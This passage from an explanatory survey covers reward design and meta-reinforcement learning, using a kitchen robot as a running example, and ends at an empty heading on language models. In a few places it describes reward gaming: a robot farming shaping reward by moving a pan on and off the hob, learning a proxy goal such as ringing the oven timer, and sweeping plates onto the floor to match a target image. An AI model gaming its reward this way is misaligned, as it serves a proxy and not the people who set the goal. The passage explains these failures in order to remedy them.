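A safety limit can break this condition. Suppose a restaurant owner wants a robot to make as many dishes as possible, provided the average risk of a fire is at most 1% a day. On low heat the robot makes 4 dishes a day with no risk, and on high heat it makes 10 with a 2% risk. The owner prefers low heat, because high heat exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the restaurant opens. Low heat then yields an average of 2 dishes a day with no risk, and high heat yields 5 with an average risk of 1%. The owner now prefers high heat, even though the coin toss adds the same chance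 of a day off to both options.

In the restaurant that opens every day, the best plan within the limit is to use high heat on half the days, which gives 7 dishes on average at exactly 1% risk. If the owner replaced the limit with a fine for each percentage point of risk, no fine would make this the only best plan. The robot would do best to use high heat every day if the fine were worth less than 3 dishes, and never to use it if the fine were worth more. At exactly 3, every mixture of the two would do equally well, including high heat every day.

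*Continuity* means that if three options are ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle option. Most people accept a gamble like this when they risk a crash to drive to a slightly better shop. An owner who gives safety absolute priority violates continuity. She prefers ten dishes to nine, and nine to a fire, but she would take nine dishes over a gamble that offered ten with even a one-in-a-billion chance of a fire. She would choose the ten dishes only if that chance were zero, so no odds make her indifferent.

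The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns the effect of an earlier experience on later preferences. Let A and B be two possible futures, t an experience that comes before either of them, and u the value that the person places on a history. The condition requires that

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big],\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le 1.$$

Putting the same experience before the two futures can shrink the difference between them, but it must not reverse which one is preferred. A tourist who prefers the beach to the museum should still prefer it after a ten-minute wait for the bus. The family that wants two different meals breaks this condition, because they prefer fish for dinner after a chicken lunch and chicken after a fish lunch. One of those lunches therefore reverses whatever preference they would have had without lunch.

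Failing the fifth condition is less serious than failing one of the others. Bowling and colleagues show that a preference that meets the first four can always be expressed as a reward if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is the amount by which the latest experience raised the value of the history so far. Computing it may require remembering the entire past.

They give a case involving risk that additional memory also resolves. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. Its designer wants a high average total but dislikes variation. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better. The agent can follow it only if its state includes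 the first number.

Even with extra memory, a reward cannot express the restaurant owner's limit, her absolute priority for safety, or the preferences of the voting family and the undecided judge. Any sum of rewards, however much of the past it depends on, produces preferences that satisfy the first four conditions.

How often real purposes fail the conditions depends partly on what counts as an outcome. Engineers often add a bonus for varied, unpredictable actions to a reward. A diner who likes chicken and fish equally, but likes it best when a robot picks between them at random, seems to break the independence condition. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies that condition only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising. Under this restriction, such bonuses follow from the conditions instead of violating them.

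One could also defend the hypothesis by denying that preferences which break the conditions are purposes. That is plausible for the voting family, whose preferences are circular. Bowling and colleagues make a related point, that people may pursue their goals irrationally even if the goals themselves meet the conditions. The defence is much less plausible for a limit on fire risk, which is an ordinary thing to want. The hypothesis is therefore false as a claim about all purposes and Markov rewards, though it holds for the large class of purposes that meet the five conditions.

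### Other languages for goals

If a purpose fails a condition, its designer can write it in another form. Abel and Ho compare a range of these "goal languages" by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Their main computational test is whether a language supports *dynamic programming*, which finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Without it, a program might have to compare whole plans, and even 20 successive choices between two actions allow about a million plans. The table gives Abel and Ho's ratings alongside kitchen examples.

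| Goal language | Example | What it can express | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | 1 for each finished dish | The baseline | Dynamic programming works |
| Constrained reward | As many dishes as possible, with an average fire risk of at most 1% | More than Markov reward | Dynamic programming works |
| Lexicographic reward | Least risk of fire first, with the number of dishes as a tie-breaker | More than Markov reward | Dynamic programming does not work |
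| Temporal logic | Never leave a lit hob unattended, and keep returning to clean the filter | More than Markov reward, including order in time | Dynamic programming works, and statements combine logically |
| Reward programs | A program that reads the week's menu and pays for each dish that appears only once | More than Markov reward, including order in time | Varies |

Languages with the same rating can still differ in what they can express. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that keeps track of what has happened and gives rewards based on that record. One that records whether lunch was chicken or fish would solve the family's problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that reward machines can express the same objectives as regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Linear temporal logic can express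 more, because it also covers infinite sequences. One example is the instruction to keep returning to clean the filter, since no record of past cleanings can show whether the robot will clean it again.

A weakness of temporal logic is that a sequence of events either satisfies a formula or does not. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore ranks policies by their probability of satisfying the formula. If the formula requires at least four dishes, the robot satisfies it no better by making ten than by making four.

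Designers also want to combine goals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned two routes to a large cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the routes might send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals before planning a route lets it collect all three. Some researchers have developed an algebra that lets designers join reward-based goals with "and", "or" and "not", under a few assumptions.

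### Changing the reward without changing the goal

Two different rewards can express the same purpose. In *reward shaping*, for example, a designer adds intermediate rewards to help a learner that would otherwise wait a long time for its first success. The robot might cook at random for weeks before finishing a dish, so its maker could add a reward of 1 for putting a pan on the hob.

That addition would be a mistake, because the robot could keep taking the pan off the hob and putting it back, earning 1 each time without ever cooking. Abel and Ho give a similar example of someone training for a marathon who rewards herself for running faster than the day before. She would earn the most reward by alternating slow and fast days, unless she also penalised herself for slowing down.

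Ng, Harada and Russell found the general remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, with the same discount, so the two cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, only the starting state is left:

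$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy that starts from the same state loses the same amount of reward, so the ranking of policies and the best behaviour stay the same. Suppose the pan has a potential of 1 on the hob and 0 in the cupboard, and γ is 0.9. Putting the pan on the hob adds 0.9 to the reward. Putting it back in the cupboard at the next step subtracts 1, which counts as 0.9 after discounting, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the two moves.

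Shaping can still greatly affect how quickly the robot learns. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists invariance, interpretability and informativeness as desirable properties of a designed reward. Potential-based shaping guarantees invariance, since it leaves the best policies unchanged, but it does not guarantee informativeness, because the maker still has to choose potentials that point the robot in a useful direction.

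### Writing the right reward

Abel and colleagues devised algorithms that efficiently find a suitable reward for small environments, if one exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so requiring acceptable policies to earn a higher return than the rest produces a list of linear inequalities. A standard solver then either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist.

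They compared a reward computed this way with a more obvious one in a well-known textbook grid. An agent has to reach a goal square and avoid a square with a fire, but with a probability of 0.35 it slips sideways. The obvious reward is 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The designer wanted the agent to be extremely cautious. Next to the fire, it should aim in a direction from which it could not slip into the flames, and rely on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, agents with the computed reward learned an acceptable policy. Agents with the obvious reward behaved, on average, slightly differently from what the designer wanted, even though the purpose could be expressed as a reward.

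The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. A designer who could supply both for a real kitchen would already know how the robot should behave there and would have little need for a learner. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This matters for a general learner because its designer often doesn't know which environment it will face.

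In practice, designers usually list the features they care about and give each a weight. Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a way to set such weights by asking people which of two courses of events they prefer. The method keeps every combination of weights that fits the answers so far. The method can't make up for a missing feature. If the list leaves out scratches on the worktop, no choice of weights will make the kitchen robot avoid them.

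A correct reward also does not determine what the robot will learn. Abel and colleagues' definition compares the returns of finished policies, and they set aside how reward affects learning. A reward may rank the intended policy first while training stops at a worse one. Even if a reward of 1 per finished dish expresses exactly what the maker wants, the robot may learn a different goal that fitted the same rewards, such as making the oven timer ring.

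## What goal does training across many tasks give a meta-learner?

Each task a meta-learner trains on can have its own reward function. The outer loop has to combine them into a single quantity before it can adjust the system, and it usually takes an average:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{M}p(M)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R_M(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

θ stands for the parameters that the outer loop adjusts. M is a task with its own rules for what follows from each action and its own reward function R_M. The weight p(M) is the share of training tasks that are of kind M. The inner sum is the return over one *trial*, which is the learner's whole time on one task, from step 0 to step T. A trial can contain several episodes, such as several dinners in the same kitchen.

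The designer can change the reward functions, the task frequencies or the length of the trials, and each change can alter which behaviour scores best.

### Two arms

The simplest tasks in this research are *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. The learner repeatedly chooses one of several arms to pull, and each pull gives a reward. Suppose there are two arms, and arm A always gives 0.6. Arm B always gives 1 in some tasks and always gives 0 in the others, and the learner can't tell which kind of task it has until it pulls B.

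The table compares pulling A every time with trying B first, then staying with B if it gives a reward and switching to A if it doesn't.

| Share of tasks in which B pays | Pulls per trial | Return from A every time | Return from trying B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| Half | 2 | 1.2 | **1.3** |
| Half | 10 | 6 | **7.7** |
| A fifth | 2 | **1.2** | 0.88 |
| A fifth | 10 | 6 | **6.32** |

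Trying B costs 0.6 in the tasks where B pays nothing, and gains 0.4 per pull in the tasks where it pays. If B pays in a share q of the tasks and a trial lasts n pulls, trying it first is better when

$$0.4\,q\,n>0.6\,(1-q).$$

If B pays in a fifth of the tasks, trying it is worthwhile in any trial of at least seven pulls. If B pays in half of them, two pulls are enough, though ten would be necessary if A's pay were raised to 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.8, a learner with ten pulls does better to stay with A when B pays in only a fifth of the tasks.

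In the last row of the table, the best strategy begins with arm B, whose average reward is only 0.2, even though 0.6 is available for certain. The learner tries B only because the information will raise its later rewards, so finding out about B is an instrumental goal. Its reward includes no bonus for novelty like the one the programmer gave the robot that opens new cupboards, although its behaviour might look like curiosity. With one pull left, the best strategy never tries B, whereas a learner that valued novelty for its own sake might still do so. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the need to explore as implicit in the objective of maximising reward over several episodes.

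A task's frequency in training can represent how likely the task is or how much it matters, and both have the same effect on the objective. Suppose B pays in a fifth of the tasks, but the designer counts the returns from those tasks four times over. Their total weight is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, equal to that of the other tasks, so the best strategy is the one for an even split. A learner with two pulls should now try B, even though B is no more likely to pay than before. Similarly, a designer who includes rare emergencies often in training because they matter will get a system that acts as if emergencies were common.

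### Learning inside a network's memory

The table shows what the best strategy would be, but training has to find it. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train recurrent neural networks across many tasks. The procedure, with the several episodes per trial that Duan and colleagues allow, is as follows:

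1. Draw a task from the task distribution and clear the network's memory.
2. At each step, show the network the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. Let the network choose an action and update its memory.
4. When an episode ends, start another in the same task without clearing the memory.
5. When the trial ends, clear the memory and draw a new task.
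6. After a batch of trials, adjust the network's weights to raise the average return per trial.
7. Once training is over, freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks.

Nobody tells the network which task it has drawn. If different tasks call for different behaviour, it can get a high average reward only by using its record of actions and rewards to work out what to do. The training in step 6 therefore favours weights that make the network learn within a trial. This learning continues after step 7 because the memory still changes.

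During training, reward determines how the outer loop changes the weights. It is also an input from which the network learns about the current task, and only this second role remains after training. When Wang and colleagues removed this input from networks trained on bandit problems, performance fell to chance. The frozen network cannot check whether the input is accurate. If an engineer sent it a 1 after every pull of B in a task where B gave no reward, it would behave exactly as it does when B gives a reward.

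In one experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a network would give up immediate reward for information. Of the eleven arms, one paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid an amount between 0.1 and 1 that revealed which arm paid 5. On the first pull, this informative arm paid 0.55 on average, and any other arm paid 1.4. Each trial lasted five pulls. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average before discounting. Trying the other arms one by one until finding the best would earn 11 on average. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, searched in this way even when Wang and colleagues gave it the true task distribution.

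Duan and colleagues' results show how trial length affects what a network learns. They compared their trained network with several hand-designed algorithms in randomly generated environments with 10 states and 5 actions. In trials of 10 episodes, the network earned 156.2 on average, and the best hand-designed algorithm earned 150.2. They think the network had learned to stop exploring sooner, since ten episodes are too few to estimate all 140 unknown quantities in such an environment. In trials of 100 episodes, the best hand-designed algorithm earned 1973.9 and the network earned 1913.7. They suggest that longer trials made the outer loop's learning problem harder.

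They also trained a network to find a target in mazes, with two episodes in each maze. In the best training run, successful routes through mazes it had not seen averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The network usually remembered where the target was, but occasionally forgot and searched again. Performance varied greatly between runs with different random starting weights.

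The network's target can also change from one trial to the next. Wang and colleagues adapted a 1949 experiment in which Harlow's monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always hid food. In the computer version, choosing one of two photographs earned a reward of 1 throughout a trial and choosing the other lost 1. Each trial used new photographs. The successful networks chose the rewarded photograph every time from the second round on, whichever they had picked first. Over many trials, such a network's goal is better described as choosing whichever photograph has been rewarded, though someone who watched a single trial might conclude that its goal was to choose, say, the picture of a teapot. Even with the better of two network designs and the best settings, only 43% of runs reached top performance.

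### Learning by changing the weights

A different method keeps ordinary weight updates as the inner loop. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, known as MAML, train the starting weights from which a learner begins each new task. For a task with loss L_M, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of the return, the learner takes a step of size α in the direction that reduces the loss. The outer loop then chooses the starting weights θ that give the lowest total loss after this step:

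$$\min_\theta\sum_M L_M\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_M(\theta)\big)$$

This changes the two-arm problem because pulls made before the update, like the kitchen robot's three practice dinners, don't count. Trying B during those pulls would be worthwhile even if B gave a reward in only one task in a thousand.

The methods also differ after training. A recurrent network with frozen weights responds to a new task's rewards by whatever rule it has learned. A MAML learner still takes steps that reduce the new task's loss, and Finn and colleagues point out that it can easily take more of them. The new task's loss function therefore continues to shape the learner, even if the starting weights suit that task badly.

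### Why training favours Bayesian behaviour

The best strategy for the two arms starts with a probability for each kind of task, based on how common it is, and uses the results from B to revise these probabilities. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it updates its probability for each possible task by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected return given those probabilities. Ortega and colleagues explain why training across tasks favours such policies even if nobody programs Bayes' rule into the system.

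Suppose arm B is now less reliable. In a fifth of the tasks it gives a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls, and in the rest it does so on 10%. Take 1,000 training trials in which the network pulls B first. B is good in 200 of them and gives a reward in 180 of these. It is bad in the other 800 and gives a reward in 80 of those. So when the first pull of B gives a reward, B is good in 180 of 260 cases, or 69%, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

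In those 260 trials, a second pull of B earns 0.65 on average and A earns 0.6, so if one pull remains, weights that make the network stay with B will score higher in training. The network doesn't have to calculate the 69%, because the training trials already contain good and bad tasks in that proportion. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered". The same reasoning applies to every history that can occur in training, so the policy with the highest possible average return is Bayes-optimal. The task distribution is the policy's *prior*, its probabilities before it has seen any evidence. The distribution also supplies the inductive bias that any learner needs.

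A policy of this kind needs a memory, but it doesn't have to remember everything. To predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, for example, it only needs to count heads and tails. If all biases are equally likely at first, the best estimate of the chance of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). "Heads, tails" and "tails, heads" lead to the same prediction, so the same memory state can represent both. Ortega and colleagues predicted that trained networks would keep summaries like these counts, and showed that the memory of one network trained on coin tosses was arranged much like a grid of the two counts.

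This is useful because it is often impossible to write down a formula for a Bayes-optimal policy, but straightforward to approximate one by training a network across tasks (*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, 2023).

### Comparing networks with Bayesian agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on tasks simple enough to have a known best solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting the tosses of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandit problems. Each trial lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten recurrent networks on each task.

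They first compared behaviour. For prediction, they measured how far each network's probabilities were from those of the Bayes-optimal predictor. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because different policies can be equally good. On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but came to behave alike.

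Two systems can behave alike and still work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states:

1. Give both systems the same inputs and record their memory states at every step.
2. Train a separate small network to translate the states of one system into states of the other.
3. Put each translated state into the second system, and compare its output with the output of the first.

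If the outputs match, the second system can *simulate* the first. The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well. The networks sometimes simulated the agents poorly, probably because they stored more than they needed, which training does not penalise. For example, a Bayes-optimal coin predictor has the same memory state after "heads, tails, heads" as after "tails, heads, heads", because the counts are equal, but a trained network may have a different state for each sequence. Both network states can translate into the predictor's single state, but that state does not determine which network state to translate back into.

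The match between outputs is better evidence than the match between states, because on the bandit problems the states of even untrained networks translated well into those of the Bayes-optimal agents. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives each history its own memory state, so a translator can recover the counts from it. A good translation shows that the network's states contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

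### Two conditions for the result

According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, the theory requires that the network be able to represent the best policy and that training find it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the same conditions for prediction. It reports that earlier experiments achieved Bayes-optimal prediction with both recurrent networks and transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

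The first condition fails if the network has too little memory. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that could see only the last few steps of a trial. Short windows made performance much worse. On some tasks, networks with a window as long as the trial did almost as well as the recurrent networks, but on others performance levelled off below that of the recurrent networks as the window grew.

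Duan and colleagues found a failure of the second condition. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, their network scored 438.9, while the Gittins index, which is optimal for endless bandit problems with discounting, scored 463.7. Random play scored about 250. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it performed as well as that method. So the network could represent the better policy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

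Training is especially likely to miss the best policy when exploring takes many steps and looks nothing like the behaviour that earns reward. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) notes that standard networks can struggle with such tasks. Suppose the kitchen robot could learn a family's tastes only by walking to the study, finding a notebook and reading it before cooking. Early in training, a robot acting more or less at random would hardly ever complete this sequence, so the outer loop would have almost no examples of its benefits. The robot might learn to cook an average dinner instead, even though reading the notebook first would earn more reward. The paper adds modules, trained by prediction, to help the network represent what it does not yet know about its task.

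So even on tasks drawn from the training distribution, a meta-learner reliably acquires the instrumental goal of gathering information only if training can reveal its value. The objective determines the best policy, but the trained network may fall short of it.

### Choosing the experience

The average doesn't show how much returns vary between tasks. If arm B always gives a reward in a fifth of the tasks and never in the others, a learner with ten pulls should try B first and switch to arm A if B gives nothing, which returns 6.32 on average. But this strategy returns only 5.4 in four out of five tasks, less than the certain 6 from always choosing A. A designer who would accept a lower average to get fewer bad results has a different purpose from the one in the formula.

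Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, change this attitude to risk by altering the training experience instead of the reward function. At each step in training, the simulator draws several possible next states. To make the agent seek risk, the simulator favours the states that the agent's own estimates rate highly. To make it avoid risk, the simulator favours those with low ratings. In a simplified case, the agent comes to value an action at approximately

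$$\text{average value}+\beta\times\text{variance},$$

where β is positive for an agent that seeks risk and negative for one that avoids it. In their experiments, agents trained in this way became sensitive to risk. These agents still maximise expected return in the training world, but that world is luckier or unluckier than the one in which they will work. The designer's choice of simulator has therefore become part of what the system is for.

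A system may also learn to learn when nobody has chosen a task distribution. Ortega and colleagues consider a predictor with a finite number of memory states that trains on one endless stream of data. At least one of those states must recur infinitely often. Each stretch of data between two visits to that state is like a separate trial, because the memory starts the same while the source of the data may be in a different condition. Training on a long enough part of the stream is then equivalent to training across many tasks.

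A robot that worked in one kitchen for years might learn in this way that every morning brings a new set of ingredients to discover, even though its maker never divided the years into tasks. Ortega and colleagues support the idea with a mathematical construction for prediction, not an experiment. They warn that people could not easily control what such a system learned to learn.

### Tasks outside the distribution

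A task that never occurs in training has zero weight in the objective. If two networks behave alike after every history that training can produce, they get the same score, however differently they behave elsewhere.

Suppose a network has trained on the original two arms, where B pays either 1 or 0, and is then given a B that pays 0.7. After trying B, one network might stay with it because 0.7 is more than A's 0.6. Another might return to A, because in training it always did so unless B paid exactly 1. Both could have earned the highest possible return in training, as could the robot that cooked and the one that made the oven timer ring. Bayes' rule can't be used to choose between them either, because no task in the prior allows a payment of 0.7, and the calculation would divide zero by zero.

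A network's behaviour outside its training conditions depends on how it generalises from them, and experiments have had mixed results. Mikulik and colleagues' networks, trained on trials of 20 steps, still performed well in trials of 30. Duan and colleagues trained their maze network on two episodes per maze and tested it on five. Its routes became slightly longer after the second episode, averaging 43.9 steps in the fifth. In larger mazes it still found the target more than 95% of the time, but its second route was as short as the first or shorter in only 71% of them, compared with 92% of the small mazes.

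Wang and colleagues trained some networks on tasks where the two arms' chances of giving a reward added up to 100%, so if one arm gave a reward on 75% of pulls, the other did on 25%. These networks did well on other tasks with the same relation, even when the percentages were different. When the arms were independent, they did worse than networks trained on independent arms. A network trained on linked arms can treat a bad result from one arm as evidence that the other is good, which is a mistake if both may be bad. The reward was the same in both kinds of task, but the method these networks had learned for pursuing it worked less well when the arms were independent.

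Designers can include more varied tasks in training, but they have little theory for choosing which ones to add. Ortega and colleagues asked what properties a set of training tasks needs for a system to generalise beyond it, but knew of no adequate formal language for describing the structure of tasks.

Grau-Moya and colleagues instead try to make an agent recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. They train several agents on the same tasks from different starting weights. These agents agree in familiar situations and tend to disagree in new ones. Another policy takes their estimates as input and is trained on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations. It learns to be cautious when the agents disagree if the unfamiliar situations in its training mostly led to low rewards, and bold if they led to high ones. Designers must decide which unfamiliar situations to include and how to reward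 them, and the agent will apply the resulting caution or boldness in situations they did not foresee.

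## How is a new goal given to a meta-learner after training?

Suppose a customer has the trained kitchen robot at home and wants the worktop clear by six every evening. She could reward the robot as it works, show it a picture of a clear worktop, clear the worktop herself while it watches, or tell it in words. Training must have prepared the robot for whichever method she uses, and with any of them it may learn a goal that differs from hers.

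### A reward during the task

The recurrent networks in Duan et al. and Wang et al. receive the reward as an input, so a customer can redirect a robot that uses one by changing what she rewards. This works only if different outcomes earned rewards in different training tasks. Suppose the families in training differed only in their taste in food. If there were eight equally common tastes, three yes-or-no rewards can be enough to identify the customer's, provided the robot chooses well which dishes to serve. But if the robot serves soup and clears up, and she presses the reward button because the worktops are clear, a Bayes-optimal robot will conclude that she likes soup. More rewards won't correct the mistake, because the robot's prior gives no probability to a family that rewards clear worktops.

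This channel is also slow, because the robot has to act before the customer can score it. If it tends to leave the gas on, she can't correct that with a score until it has left the gas on at least once.

### A reward stated in advance

If the customer can state the reward beforehand, the robot doesn't need these trials. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the aim of *zero-shot reinforcement learning* as agents that perform optimally on any reward function they receive, with no further training or planning. The learners in reward-free exploration could also take any reward after exploring, but they then had to plan. Touati and Ollivier removed the planning with a method called *forward-backward representations* in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021).

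The method relies on counting future visits, as does Abel and colleagues' algorithm for finding a reward. Suppose the robot can expect three discounted visits to the sink and one to the hob under some policy. If someone changes the reward per visit from 1 to 0 at the sink and from 2 to 4 at the hob, the policy's value falls from 5 to 4, and the robot can calculate this without any new experience. However, these visit counts apply only to that policy, and a different policy may be best under the new rewards.

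Touati and Ollivier therefore train a whole family of policies at once. Each policy has a label z, a list of numbers called a *task vector*. Two networks, F and B, together predict the visits:

$$\text{visits to }s'\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The forward network F summarises where policy z leads after action a in state s. The backward network B describes each state as a place to arrive at, and ρ(s′) is how common that state is in the training data. The procedure is as follows:

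1. Record many transitions (a state, an action and the next state) without any rewards.
2. Draw task vectors at random. For each one, train F and B so that the visits predicted after an action match the state that follows plus the discounted visits predicted from there.
3. Let policy z choose the action with the highest value of F(s,a,z)ᵀz.
4. When a reward r arrives, compute its task vector by averaging r(s)B(s) over states from the data. For a target state, use B of that state.
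5. Follow the policy with that label.

This works because an action's value is the sum of the predicted visits to each state multiplied by the reward there. Under policy z, this value is F(s,a,z)ᵀz_r, where z_r is the vector from step 4. A robot following the policy labelled z_r always picks the action with the highest value under that policy, which is the standard condition for an optimal policy. The policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if F and B predict the visits exactly.

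In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) tested forward-backward representations on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. One was a maze with 20 target places, and the others had simulated bodies that had to walk, run, jump or flip. The learners trained only on recorded transitions, in three datasets collected by different exploration methods. After training, they received each task as 10,000 states labelled with rewards, or in the maze as a target place. On average, forward-backward representations reached 81% of the score of a standard algorithm trained on the same data with the task's rewards included, and they reached 85% on one of the datasets. The best of ten rival methods averaged 74%.

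These environments were small and involved no chance. The recorded data also limit which tasks the system can do, so a robot whose data include no lifted lids won't be able to work out how to lift one. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, performance drops when the training dataset is small and lacks variety, a problem that Jeen and colleagues addressed in 2024 with a more conservative version of the method.

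The length of the task vector also limits which rewards the system can optimize exactly, although a short vector is sometimes enough. The position of a rotating spice rack with 12 places could be described with 12 numbers, one for each place, but Touati and colleagues show that two, the sine and cosine of the rack's angle, are enough to compute the best way to turn it to any place. In continuous environments, however, a vector of 50 numbers gives exactly optimal policies only for a 50-dimensional family of rewards.

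Touati and colleagues think large problems will require some prior assumption about the tasks. In one earlier experiment, F received images while B received only the agent's position, so the system could take on any reward that depended on position. A kitchen robot built this way would go to the worktop on request but could not take "a clear worktop" as a goal, because its maker chose to give B only the robot's position.

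*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the training "pseudo reward-free" because it needs task vectors even though nobody supplies rewards. These vectors play much the same role as a meta-learner's task distribution. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) adds that a designer who knows how likely each later task is should optimise the representation for those tasks, which forward-backward training does not do.

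Even when F and B are exact, the standard method cannot reliably find the best policy for some goals. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a small example in which the best policy is to choose evenly at random, and the standard method may fail to find it. The diner who likes a random choice between chicken and fish has this kind of preference. The paper proposes a variant that can recover such policies. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines when exact representations can exist and proposes a simpler variant that performed 24% better on average in the paper's zero-shot tests.

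### A picture or a demonstration

A target state is the easiest goal to give a robot with forward-backward representations, because B turns it directly into a task vector. But a target state doesn't specify how to reach it. If the customer's photograph shows only the worktop, the robot can match it by sweeping the plates onto the floor. If the photograph shows the whole kitchen with the blind down, the robot may lower the blind as well.

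A demonstration can also supply a task vector. If the reward for each state is how often the demonstrator visited it, relative to how common it is in the data, step 4 reduces to averaging B over the states in the demonstration. According to *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pirotta and colleagues (2024) and Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) extended forward-backward representations to imitation. Researchers call pretrained controllers that can take on many tasks in this way *behavioural foundation models*.

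The average includes everything the demonstrator did. If the customer dries her hands on a towel after clearing the worktop, the task vector will steer the robot towards the towel as well as the plates. More demonstrations can weaken the effect of an occasional habit, but they won't help if she reaches for the towel every time, because the recordings would look the same whether she wanted only a clear worktop or also wanted to stand by the towel.

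### A written reward as evidence

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* points out that zero-shot methods don't account for uncertainty about the reward they are given, so the resulting policy may go to the state with the highest estimated reward and stay there. If the customer or maker has written the wrong reward, the robot will still try to maximize it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. A designer usually writes a reward with certain environments in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there. The robot therefore assumes that

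$$P(\tilde r\mid r^{*})\propto\exp\big(\beta\,V_{r^{*}}(\pi_{\tilde r})\big),$$

where r̃ is the written reward, r* is the intended one, and π_r̃ is the behaviour that the written reward produces in the environments the designer had in mind. V measures how good that behaviour is by the intended reward, and β represents how reliably the designer picks rewards that work well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward.

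Suppose the maker wrote a reward of 1 per dish and no penalty for unattended gas flames. He may not mind them, or he may think one is as bad as losing 10 dishes. The robot starts with a 20% probability that he minds. In the customer's home, it can cook 5 dishes a day if it leaves a flame unattended and 4 if it doesn't. If it took the written reward literally, it would leave the flame unattended.

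If none of the training kitchens had gas, a penalty for leaving a flame would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. A maker who minded the robot leaving a flame was therefore as likely to omit the penalty as one who didn't, so the probability that the maker minds stays at 20%. Leaving a flame is then worth 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 3 dishes on average, so the robot does better to cook 4 dishes safely.

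In another case, the training kitchens have gas and offer the same choice between 5 dishes and 4. The maker can only write the penalty or leave it out, and β is 1. A maker who didn't mind flames would leave it out with a probability of 73%. One who minded would leave it out with a probability of about 0.01%, because the result would be worth −5 to him instead of 4. Since the penalty is missing, the probability that the maker minds falls to about 0.004%, and the robot leaves the flame. The written reward is the same in both cases, but the missing penalty is evidence of what the maker wants only if he had gas in mind.

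The result depends on the prior. If the robot had started with a 5% probability that the maker minded, leaving the flame would have been worth 4.5 dishes even with no gas in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of several rewards drawn from its probability distribution, instead of relying on the average. In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and planning for the worst case keeps the robot off the lava it later meets. The same caution could keep a kitchen robot away from a harmless electric kettle if no training kitchen had one.

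### Do language models take a reward in their input as a goal?

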